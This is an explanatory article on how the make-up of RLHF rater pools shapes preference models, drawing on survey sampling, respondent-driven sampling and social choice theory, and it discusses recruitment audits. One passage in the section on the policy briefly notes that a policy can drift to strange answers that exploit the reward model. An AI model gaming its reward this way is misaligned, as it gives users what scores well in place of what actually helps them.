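# How a narrow pool of raters shapes the preference models used to train AI

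## How preference models learn from raters, and why raters are a sample

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. It can then write fluently, but it hasn't yet been trained to make its answers useful, polite or careful. Developers therefore train it further, partly on people's judgements of its answers. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a statistical model called a preference model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the preference model scores highly.

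The people who make the comparisons are called raters, and all the raters whose judgements enter one training dataset make up its pool. A pool is small compared with the public that uses the finished system, and developers don't usually draw it from that public at random. The preferences a system acquires therefore depend partly on who was in the pool. Survey statisticians have long studied similar problems, and much of what they know applies here once it is clear how the training works.

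### From comparisons to a reward model

Preference models learn from pairwise comparisons, in which a rater sees a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt was a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. Comparing answers is easier than writing them, since most people can tell which of two replies is more tactful but far fewer could write the ideal one.

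To learn from such choices, developers need a rule that links them to a score. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), a number for how good the answer is, and that the probability of preferring y to another answer y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

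The function σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, each wins half the time. A gap of 0.85 gives the higher-reward answer a 70% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same constant to both rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can measure the gap between two answers but not how good either is in absolute terms.

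A reward model estimates the hidden rewards. It is a neural network, often a copy of the language model with the final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its parameters to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the answer the rater chose and y_l is the one the rater rejected.

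Suppose many raters judge the same pair of answers, and let p be the share of labels that favour y. The loss is then lowest when σ of the reward gap equals p, that is, when the gap is log(p / (1 − p)). A flexible enough reward model will therefore reproduce the vote share in the pool. Real datasets seldom hold many labels for one pair, and the network has to generalise from one prompt to the next, but the vote share is still its training target.

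### From the reward model to the policy

The AI model that produces the answers is the policy. In the last stage of RLHF the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself this process tends to go wrong, because the reward model is reliable only for answers resembling those that raters saw, and the policy can drift to strange answers that happen to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty. The policy maximises

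average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model).

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalises that movement, so a high β keeps the policy close to the starting model. With a low β, even a small reward gap can change the policy's behaviour a lot, which is how training can enlarge a skew that was modest in the labels.

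Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a separate reward model is unnecessary. They began with a known solution to the penalised problem, in which the best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging this equation shows that the reward for which a given policy is optimal is β × log(policy probability / starting probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only reward differences. The resulting loss is written in terms of the policy and the raters' choices, so developers can train the policy on the comparisons directly. In tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, direct preference optimisation (DPO) matched or outperformed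 the older two-stage procedure.

Who the raters are still matters with DPO, because it uses the same labels and the same Bradley-Terry assumption. The difference is that the policy itself serves as the reward model. The term "preference model" covers any learned representation of raters' choices, whether it is in a separate network or inside the policy.

Developers now train models on other signals besides human comparisons. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check whether an answer is right, and developers use the result as the reward. They also have AI models do some of the comparing, at much lower cost. Liu and colleagues regard automatic checks as a complement to RLHF, since a checker can't assess tone, helpfulness or style, and they note that many systems with AI judges keep some human supervision as an anchor. Training therefore still depends on raters where people most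 legitimately disagree.

### Raters as a sample

The Bradley-Terry formula has one reward function and no index for the rater. As Liu and colleagues point out, using it means assuming that every rater's choices come from the same underlying preferences. When raters' preferences differ, the fitting procedure produces no warning. It matches the overall vote share, an average over the kinds of people in the pool, weighted by how many labels each kind supplied.

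An average over the pool is useful only as an estimate of the preferences of the target population, the people the model is meant to represent. In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) explicitly compare preference labeling with surveys. A rater choosing the more helpful of two replies is doing much the same thing as a respondent in a web survey, and in both cases the answers are useful only if they are accurate and come from people who resemble the relevant population. But a survey reports a percentage, whereas a preference dataset is used to teach a pattern that will apply to new prompts, so it matters less that the labels on any one item mirror public opinion. The dataset as a whole should still represent the population's views.

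The pool's average can differ from the population's because of random error or selection bias. Random error arises by chance, so another batch of labels collected in the same way would have come out slightly differently. Selection bias is a systematic difference between those who take part and those who do not. Eckman and colleagues give the example of a health insurance survey that recruits people in doctors' waiting rooms. These people are more likely than others to be insured, so the survey will overstate coverage every time it is run.

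The bias arises only when some characteristic affects who becomes a rater, and the same characteristic, or a related one, affects which labels a person gives. Eckman and colleagues give the example of a keen cyclist annoyed by cars in bike lanes, who may be more willing than most people to label photographs of possible violations and more likely to see a violation in them. The effect on labels is weak when raters tell cats from dogs, but probably not when they judge which of two replies is more helpful or less offensive, so Eckman and colleagues expect RLHF to be more exposed to this bias than older kinds of labelling. The effect on who becomes a rater is easy to document. Of the workers who labelled data for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, 22% were Filipino and another 22% Bangladeshi.

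Collecting more data reduces random error but not selection bias. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) showed this by comparing three online surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. By May 2021, a survey that recruited through Facebook and drew about 250,000 responses a week overstated uptake by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with some 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses and given tablets if they lacked internet access, was off by about 4 points, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

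How can a quarter of a million people do worse than a thousand? Bradley and colleagues split the error of a sample average into three factors:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × s.

Here N is the size of the population, n is the size of the sample, and s is the standard deviation of the answers in the population. The factor ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero. Without it, even a small correlation can produce a large error. With 250 million adults and 250,000 responses, the middle factor is about 32, and s is about 0.5 for a yes-or-no question on which people divide evenly. A correlation of just 0.01 then produces an error of 16 percentage points. By the paper's estimate, the Facebook survey was at one stage no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people, yet its margin of error was too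 narrow to see on a graph. Meng (2018) had already described this problem as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves" and named it the Big Data Paradox in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*.

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, use survey theory to argue that the same point applies to alignment data. Of the errors they list, including recruiting from the wrong population and losing people who decline to take part, only sampling error shrinks as the dataset grows. They conclude that developers should rely less on observed preferences and more on explicit axioms. That goes much further than the statistics require, since survey researchers facing the same errors did not give up on surveys. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same distinction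 to raters' condition while they work. Averaging over many labels removes the effect of fatigue or distress if it shifts judgements at random around a stable preference, but not if working conditions push most raters the same way for months, even when the raters never influence one another. They offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, with no measurements yet, but the logic is the same as for selection.

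### An example with two groups

Suppose the target population is split equally between two groups, A and B, and a prompt has two answers, y and y′. A member of A prefers y with probability 0.7, and a member of B prefers it with probability 0.3. A person chosen at random from the whole population then prefers y with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50. A reward model that represented this population would give the two answers equal rewards.

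If the pool is instead 70% A and 30% B, the probability that a label favours y becomes 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and the fitted reward gap is log(0.58 / 0.42), or about 0.32 in favour of y. The error of 0.08 in the probability is A's surplus share of the pool (0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20) multiplied by the difference in taste between the groups (0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4). The average is therefore unbiased if the groups agree on the question or the pool is balanced.

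That product does not depend on the number of labels. With 100 independent labels, a 95% confidence interval around 0.58 runs from about 0.48 to 0.68, which is wide enough to include the true value of 0.50. With 10,000 labels it runs from 0.57 to 0.59, which excludes the true value. Collecting more labels from the same raters gives a more precise estimate of their views, and hiring more raters through the same channel gives a more precise estimate of the views of the people it reaches, but neither changes the 70%.

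### Chains of referral

One possible explanation for a figure like 70% is that people already in a pool recruit others like themselves. Public-health researchers have a theory of samples that grow this way, because they have had no other way to sample some groups.

Heckathorn (1997), in *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, introduced the method of that name for hidden populations, which have no membership list to sample from and whose members may put themselves at risk by coming forward. It was first used with people who inject drugs in several small Connecticut cities, according to *Seroprevalence of select bloodborne pathogens and associated risk behaviors*, and is now regularly used to track HIV. Researchers choose a few first recruits, called seeds, usually for convenience and not at random. Each seed answers the questionnaire and receives a few numbered coupons to pass to acquaintances in the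 same population. Anyone who brings in a coupon can take part and then gets coupons to pass on. Studies typically pay people both for taking part and for each person they recruit. The seeds' recruits form the first wave, their recruits form the second, and so on. The coupon numbers show who recruited whom, and participants also report how many members of the population they know, which lets researchers weight the results. Kim, Gile and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing snowball sampling and RDS*, explain that researchers deliberately keep the numbers of seeds and coupons small so that the chains grow long, which makes the final sample depend less on the seeds. In the European survey they reanalysed, between 5 and 9 seeds per country led to samples of 183 to 400 men, and the longest chain ran to 21 waves. Chains can also fail to grow. Leonard (2025), in *Conducting Respondent-Driven Sampling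 with Ethnic Minority Populations*, lists a study of Polish immigrants in London in which 711 of the 778 participants were seeds.

Homophily, the tendency of people to know and refer people like themselves, keeps a sample tied to its seeds. Gile and Handcock (2009), in a later paper also called *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, found that high homophily makes the estimates less certain and strengthens the effect of badly chosen seeds. Two extreme cases show why seeds matter more when homophily is high. Suppose about half the population belongs to group A, but 70% of the seeds do, and everyone recruits the same number of people. If people refer only members of their own group, every later wave will also be 70% A, however large the sample becomes. If they refer members of the population at random, the first wave they recruit will already be about half A.

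The definition combines two things that Crawford, Aronow and colleagues (2015) distinguish in *Identification of homophily and preferential recruitment in respondent-driven sampling*. They use "homophily" to mean that people mostly know people like themselves, and "preferential recruitment" to mean that people who know a variety of others give their coupons to the similar ones. Researchers can sometimes offset homophily by choosing diverse seeds, but they have little control over whom a participant invites. Crawford and colleagues also prove that an ordinary respondent-driven sampling study cannot measure either precisely, because it records only the ties through which a coupon was passed.

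The theory of referral chains applies to rater pools only by analogy. Many raters sign up through crowdwork platforms such as Prolific or Amazon's Mechanical Turk, without a coupon from an acquaintance, and preference datasets do not reliably identify raters or who recruited them. The theory is useful here only to the extent that earlier raters affect who joins later. Whether they do, how strongly, and which of the formulas still hold for rater pools are separate questions, and each needs evidence about raters themselves.

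## Deciding whose preferences the model should represent

In the two-group example, the pool was biased because 70% of it came from group A, while A made up only half of the target population. If the developer instead wanted to represent the product's users, and 70% of them belonged to A, the same pool would have the right mix. Developers have to choose the target first, because the labels can't show which one is correct. The choice depends on why they ask raters for judgements.

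### What raters are for

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible reasons for using raters' judgments. On the extension model, raters apply the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge, and a designer who disagrees with a rater can overrule the label. OpenAI's researchers took this view of InstructGPT, writing that they were aligning it to their own preferences. The best raters for this purpose are those who best predict what the designers would say. They needn't resemble the public, and the large share of Filipino and Bangladeshi workers in the InstructGPT pool matters only if it made those predictions worse.

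On the evidence model, raters know something that the designers don't. It may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, in which case the raters should be people with the relevant knowledge. It may also be a community's opinion, such as whether an expression is offensive. A few people with an unusually good sense of the community's standards could in principle supply that, but Coyne's default is a pool that represents each group in proportion to its size, as an opinion poll does. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic leaned towards the evidence model in 2022, when they let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

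Under the authority model, the raters' choice gives the developer a reason to act because of who the raters are, even if nobody can show that the choice was correct. Coyne accepts that a lone crowdworker lacks this authority. A group might have it, like a small legislature, if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to defer to them. Since nobody elected the raters, their claim to authority depends entirely on being representative, so people who happened to sign up on a crowdwork platform have a weak claim.

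The models also call for different responses to disagreement. A developer who wants raters to extend the designers' views, or to report facts, can reasonably test them against an answer key and drop those who score poorly. But if the raters are meant to represent a population, the same test removes people for holding the views they were there to represent. Coyne finds smaller inconsistencies of this kind throughout the published work on RLHF, and recommends separate procedures for separate questions. Designers would decide an assistant's tone, for example, while a representative group would decide whether it takes a stand on political controversies. Coyne admits that this leaves open how much each should count when they conflict, but using a single pool for everything has the same problem and makes it harder to see.

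### Diverse and representative pools

A pool is diverse if its members differ in many relevant ways, and representative if its groups appear in roughly the same proportions as in the population. A pool that is 70% A and 30% B contains both groups, but it does not represent a population split evenly between them. A paper can easily report diversity as though it were enough. *HPSv3* (2025), a paper on people's preferences among AI-generated images, describes its raters as a well-balanced and diverse group that includes students, artists and engineers, yet 88.95% of them were aged between 18 and 40. The paper names a target of sorts, "fashion-conscious consumers", and the age range may be about right for them.

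For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to prompts where the ideal behaviour is a matter of opinion. They varied widely in age, education and use of AI. But about a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to read English. OpenAI acknowledged that the language requirement introduced selection bias.

A rater pool needs the right proportions to estimate an average, but finding out what could go wrong with an answer requires a rater who would notice the problem. Coyne points out that outsiders often can't foresee how a decision will harm people in a different situation. If those people belong to a small group, a random sample can easily miss them. For example, a random sample of 50 people has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of including no one from a group that makes up 2% of the population. A developer can deliberately recruit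 more people from that group and still estimate the population average, as long as each of their labels is given less weight.

### Candidates for the target population

Users are the obvious candidates because they read the answers and know what they were trying to get done. *Users as Annotators* (2025) adds that people now ask language models about so many subjects that hired raters may not be familiar with the topic of a prompt. But developers can monitor hired raters closely, while some users will click on an answer without much attention. Users may also not represent everyone who needs the system. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical college-admissions assistant that learns from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. The wealthier customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US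 aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less, which greatly harms the few who depend on it.

A nation's adults are a better target where citizens share the consequences of a policy. Coyne's example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The question has a factual answer, but refusing to give it raises questions of democratic legitimacy, which Coyne thinks call for public input. National populations are also a practical target because developers can compare a pool of raters with census figures. Anthropic has tried asking the public for written principles instead of comparisons. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), its researchers reduced suggestions from a thousand people to 75 principles, which overlapped by about half with the company's own. The resulting model did equally well on performance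 benchmarks and was less biased. Still, it isn't obvious why a system used all over the world should follow the preferences of one nation's adults.

Users and citizens can both harm other people. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) distinguishes those who build, sell, regulate or use AI systems from everyone the systems affect, directly or indirectly, and treats alignment as a negotiation among them. The case for including outsiders is clearest when a user wants help with a scam and the intended victim would prefer that the system refuse. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) holds that there must at least be limits on what users can get AI systems to do to others.

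Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, set out a more ambitious argument for consulting everyone affected. Reasonable people disagree about values, and nobody can prove whose values are correct, so developers can't justify the rules they build into a system by showing that they are right. Giving everyone affected a say might justify the rules politically. Steingrüber and Baum consider the argument incomplete because it still has to show that a system's training can coerce its users at all, and that a democratic procedure would make the coercion legitimate. Sampling the people affected is also difficult because nobody has a list of them, and they change from one prompt to the next.

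The case for relying on experts is strongest for tasks with correct answers. Defenders of large crowds often appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem: if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, as may happen when a misconception is common, the majority is right about 2% of the time. A perfectly representative pool would then pass the misconception on to the reward model. Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem also applies to a panel of experts, and that it assumes there is a correct answer, which may not exist on questions of value.

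Hiring experts changes the labels. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) used MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. But across the whole dataset, the two experts on a pair disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. Either the experts made many mistakes or many of the pairs had no single correct choice.

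### Two meanings of "the average preference"

Even if the pool exactly matches the developer's target population, the developer still has to specify what the reward model should estimate about these people, which statisticians call the estimand. "The average preference" doesn't fully specify an estimand because it has more than one meaning.

In the running example, members of A prefer y with probability 0.7 and members of B with probability 0.3, and the symmetry hides the ambiguity. Raise A's probability to 0.9 and keep the groups equal in size. The average probability is (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6, and the corresponding reward gap, or log-odds, is

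log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405.

But one could also work out the log-odds for each group and then average them:

[log(0.9 / 0.1) + log(0.3 / 0.7)] / 2 = (2.197 − 0.847) / 2 = 0.675.

A gap of 0.675 corresponds to a probability of 0.66. The results differ because log-odds rise more steeply as a probability approaches 1, so a nearly unanimous group has more influence on the second average. Medical statisticians call this non-collapsibility. In *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, Kahan, Blette and colleagues (2024) reanalysed a trial that assigned treatments to whole groups of participants. The treatment's odds ratio was 1.38 under one estimand and 1.83 under another, and only the larger was statistically significant.

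A pooled reward model estimates 0.405, since training fits it to the overall vote share. If each group's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, 0.675 is the average of the two groups' reward gaps. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue that average reward is the natural target for a single policy. Choosing the average over the pooled estimate can reverse a ranking. In the Pell Grant case, suppose 20% of customers have low incomes and pick the answer that mentions the grant 99% of the time, while the other 80% pick it 30% of the time. The vote share is 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.438, so the pooled reward model scores that answer below its rival. The weighted average of the two groups' log-odds is +0.24, which puts the same answer ahead. Correcting the pool's proportions wouldn't help if they already match the target population.

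Average reward isn't necessarily a better quantity to estimate than vote share, which is easier to interpret. Average reward treats people who nearly always make the same choice as caring more than people who waver, but people can be very consistent about trivial things. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Ordinary preference data can't reveal the average reward. A vote share of 0.6 could equally come from a population in which everyone prefers y with probability 0.6, where the average reward gap is 0.405. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no learning method can always recover even the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the problem arises even with two answers.

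Differences between raters are easier to estimate if the dataset records which labels came from the same person. Suppose each rater makes the same comparison twice, choosing independently each time. If everyone has a 0.6 probability of picking response y, a rater picks it both times with probability 0.36. If half the raters have a probability of 0.9 and half 0.3, the average is still 0.6, but the probability that a randomly chosen rater picks y both times is (0.81 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.45. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same rater to estimate how much rewards vary between people, and then partly correct DPO for that variation.

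### Borda count and the choice of comparisons

When a prompt has three or more answers, the vote shares on different pairs may not fit any single set of rewards, so the reward model can only approximate them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer to the same prompt.

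The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model free to give each answer any score, and pairs drawn uniformly at random. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that works however often each answer turns up in the comparisons. At the best fit, every answer y satisfies

Borda count of y = average over opponents z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is how often y wins, and the right side is how often the reward model predicts it will. The two are equal at the best fit, because otherwise raising or lowering r(y) would improve the fit. Since the right side always increases with r(y), an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

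An option's ranking therefore depends on which other options it is compared with. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Over all the pairwise contests, red gets 7 votes, blue 6 and green 2, so red has the highest Borda count even though three of the five people prefer blue to red. If green is removed, blue wins by three votes to two, although nobody's preferences have changed.

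Changing how often an answer appears can also change how the answers rank. Shirali and colleagues tested this on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, treating the response options as the competing answers. They could change the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top option on 136 by varying how often each option served as an opponent, without removing any. The risk is greater with language models because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and each paraphrase counts as another opponent.

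The ranking also depends on how developers record votes. Many keep only the majority's choice for each pair, and Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the colour example, blue would then come first, since it beats both red and green. Real reward models also differ from those in the theorem because they use the same parameters to score every answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model with a fixed set of features can rank one answer above another when every rater prefers the reverse.

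### One vote per rater or one vote per comparison

Standard training gives every comparison the same weight, so a rater who labels 1,000 pairs has a hundred times the influence of one who labels 10. Raters differ a lot in how much they label. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, which drew on 3,603 people in five countries. The median rater completed 26 conversations, and some completed many more.

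Even if a pool has 50 raters from each group, matching the target population, one group can supply more of the labels. If each member of A labels 70 pairs and each member of B labels 30, A supplies 3,500 of the 5,000 labels, or 70%. With the original probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the expected share of labels favouring y is then 0.58, the same as if A had made up 70% of the raters. Checking the raters' demographics would not reveal this imbalance. A developer can give each rater equal total weight by dividing the weight of each label by the number of labels its rater supplied, which brings the expected share back to 0.50.

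Kahan and colleagues describe the same choice in medical trials, where researchers can give equal weight to every patient or to every hospital. *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a consensus document on such trials, makes it part of defining what a trial is meant to measure. It is a separate choice from the one between 0.405 and 0.675, so there are four candidates for "the average preference". With A's probability at 0.9 again, B's at 0.3, and A supplying 70% of the labels, they are:

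| | Log-odds of the average probability | Average of the log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One vote per rater | 0.405 | 0.675 |
| One vote per comparison | 0.944 | 1.284 |

Ordinary training would produce 0.944. One vote per rater is the natural choice if the aim is to represent people, because raters would seem to lack the authority of a miniature legislature if some had a hundred votes. One vote per comparison makes more sense when raters report facts, because a hundred careful checks are worth more than one, whoever makes them.

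Whether developers count per label or per rater matters little if how much people label is unrelated to what they prefer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calculated one of its statistics both ways and found differences of less than one point in every category. Developers can run that check only if they record who supplied each label. Counting per rater also makes the estimate noisier, because someone who judged a single pair has as much influence as someone who judged a thousand.

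## Tracing how raters are recruited and screened

A developer that has chosen a target population can compare the pool with it, but the comparison won't show how the pool got its make-up. Suppose the pool in the two-group example has 200 raters, 140 from A and 60 from B. Perhaps 500 members of each group applied, and 140 from A but only 60 from B passed the screening test. Or perhaps 700 members of A and 300 of B applied, and one in five of each passed. The developer should look at the test in the first case but not in the second, where the applicants were already 70% A and the test didn't change that share.

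An audit therefore has to follow recruitment in the order in which it happened, with a separate record for each step.

| Question | Record to ask for | What stays hidden without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who could have joined? | Adverts and eligibility rules, with dates | Groups that had no chance of joining |
| Whom did recruiters approach first? | The first hires and the channel each came through, including subcontractors | Whether a large pool grew out of a few social circles |
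| Who referred whom? | Each rater's referrer, under coded identities | Clusters of raters who know one another |
| Who passed screening? | The test, its answer key, the cutoff, and passes and failures by group | Opinions that the test removed |
| Who stayed? | Start and end dates, and reasons for leaving | Whether those who left judged differently |
| Who did most of the work? | The number of labels from each rater | A few people's dominance of the dataset |

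Vendors that hire raters for a developer often hold these records, so the developer may need to write access to them into the contract.

### Who could have joined

Job requirements can narrow the pool of raters before anyone applies. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* is a 2026 job listing from a San Francisco company that recruits specialists to produce training data for AI laboratories. The job was to write research questions, answers and evaluation materials for $50 to $60 an hour. Applicants needed a Mac with a recent operating system. They also had to be current or recent master's students, or have a bachelor's degree from a "prestigious institution" and two to three years' experience. Each requirement may help with the job, but together they exclude most adults, however fairly the company treats those who apply. Weighting the labels can't correct for a group's exclusion, because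 that group produced no labels.

The rules also change. Under Mercor's May 2026 guidance, a listing with no stated location was open by default to people in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union. By December, Mercor had opened such listings to people anywhere, though it paid referrers only for recruits in countries where it could contract and pay them. An auditor who read only the December version would wrongly assume that these listings had been open worldwide in the spring.

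### Whom recruiters approached first

A project's first raters are its closest equivalent to seeds, and a recruiter in a hurry may take them from an existing group. In a 2025 episode of Lenny's Podcast called *Why experts writing AI evals is creating the fastest-growing companies in history*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said the company had hired everyone from the Harvard Lampoon, a student humour magazine, to help make models funnier. These raters are presumably good at jokes, but they also came from one university and had already worked together. A table of their ages and nationalities wouldn't show either fact.

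Foody also said that Mercor can find the experts a laboratory asks for within 24 hours, so it probably relies heavily on people it already knows about. A laboratory may also get its raters through another vendor. Before Mercor sold directly to laboratories, a crowdsourcing company used Mercor's platform to hire more than 1,000 people. A developer that bought labels from that company would have had to ask Mercor, two contracts away, how those people were found.

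### Who referred whom

Under its referral rules, Mercor pays a referrer 20% of a recruit's earnings, up to a cap. For hourly work, the cap is four times the hourly rate in the recruit's first eligible job, so the referrer reaches it after the recruit has worked 20 hours. At the average pay of $106 an hour that Mercor advertises, the cap is $424. Referrers needn't work for Mercor. They can upload a list of their LinkedIn contacts, which Mercor matches against open jobs, and they can ask the company to approach a promising contact.

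Mercor recommends referring people one has worked with directly, because such referrals succeed far more often than cold outreach. This is sensible hiring advice, but former colleagues are likely to share a profession and an education, so it encourages something close to the preferential recruitment that Crawford and colleagues describe.

Like respondent-driven sampling, Mercor's referral scheme pays people for recruits and tracks them with codes, but it lacks the limits that make the sampling method work. Public-health researchers give each participant only a few coupons, whereas a Mercor referral link can bring in up to 100 people in any 30 days. One well-connected person could therefore recruit a large share of the people on a project, with few further rounds of referral to dilute that person's influence.

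A laboratory could check whether this has happened. Mercor's *Expert Referral Program Terms and Conditions* provide for a unique code that links each recruit to a referrer, so there is a record of who referred whom. That record will show no referrer for someone who hears about the work from a friend but signs up without the link, and it may list a stranger as the referrer of someone who clicked a publicly posted link. The uploaded contacts could still be useful because they include people who were never invited, and an ordinary respondent-driven sampling study has no record of those ties.

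How many of Mercor's raters come through referral is less clear. TBPN Digest's *Mercor hits $500M ARR run rate in 17 months* (2025), a summary of an interview with Foody, describes the contractor network as growing primarily through referrals but gives no percentage. Mercor's referral page has the slogan "Referrals are 10× more likely to get hired", without the hiring rates behind it. If the comparison is with all other applicants, the share of hires who came by referral is

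10f / (10f + 1 − f),

where f is the referred share of applicants. With f at 1%, referrals would make up 9% of hires, and with f at 10% they would make up 53%. They would be the majority as soon as more than one applicant in 11 had a referrer. The tenfold difference isn't evidence of favouritism, since referrers may simply pick strong candidates, and Mercor maintains that it assesses everyone individually. But whatever the reason for it, the pool fills up with the referrers' acquaintances.

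Word of mouth matters even on platforms with no referral scheme. Gray, Suri and colleagues found in *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* that crowdworkers use their contacts to find well-paid tasks and reputable employers. Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016) then mapped these contacts on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*. They posted a task that paid $1 and asked workers to choose a nickname, answer questions about themselves, and swap nicknames with other workers they knew. When a worker entered someone's nickname, the two were linked on a shared map.

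In August and September 2015, 10,354 people completed the task, which Yin and colleagues considered close to a census of active workers. Only 1,389 of them, or 13.4%, had a link to another worker. Indian workers made up 13% of those with links, but on average 78% of an Indian worker's contacts were also Indian. Workers also tended to know others who had similar experience on the platform, used the same forums or preferred the same kinds of task. Yin and colleagues found no strong, consistent tendency for people to know others of the same age, gender or education. If referrals followed these links, an audit that checked only age and gender could miss most of their effect.

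The connected workers also found the task sooner, so a developer that closes a task once it has enough labels may disproportionately recruit people who hear about work from one another. This is a reasonable inference from the study, but the study did not measure it. Its map shows which workers talked to each other, but not whether they recruited each other. The map is also more than ten years old, and the large majority of workers on it reported no contacts.

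### Who passed screening

Screening can select for the researchers' own opinions. For InstructGPT, OpenAI tested candidates partly on their agreement with its researchers, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains. The company hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI, and chose them from a larger group of candidates using four criteria:

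- how often a candidate agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to arouse strong negative feelings;
- how often a candidate agreed with the researchers' rankings of several answers to the same prompt;
- how well a candidate answered delicate prompts, scored by the researchers from 1 to 7;
- which topics and cultural groups a candidate felt able to judge for sensitive speech.

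The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the first two measures and a score of 6 on the third, but made the final choice subjectively. The question about cultural groups was a substitute for demographic quotas, which OpenAI said it could not use for legal reasons.

*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) presents this kind of screening as a way to get high-quality feedback. OpenAI said it wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at identifying potentially harmful answers. But two of its four screening measures scored candidates on their agreement with the researchers, so a candidate who understood a group's preferences better than the researchers did could have scored lower as a result. An auditor would need the answers of both rejected and hired candidates to tell how often that happened.

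Screening didn't make InstructGPT's raters unusually uniform. OpenAI hired a second, unscreened group from the same vendors to see whether people who hadn't helped train the model would also like its answers. Raters in this group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. People can agree with the researchers often enough to pass a screening test and still disagree with one another on many other questions.

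The published demographics of this pool come from a voluntary, anonymous survey that OpenAI sent to its roughly 40 contractors, of whom 19 replied. Among those who replied, 22% were Filipino and 22% were Bangladeshi, or about four people each, and 17% were American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. Replies from the remaining contractors could have changed any of these figures substantially.

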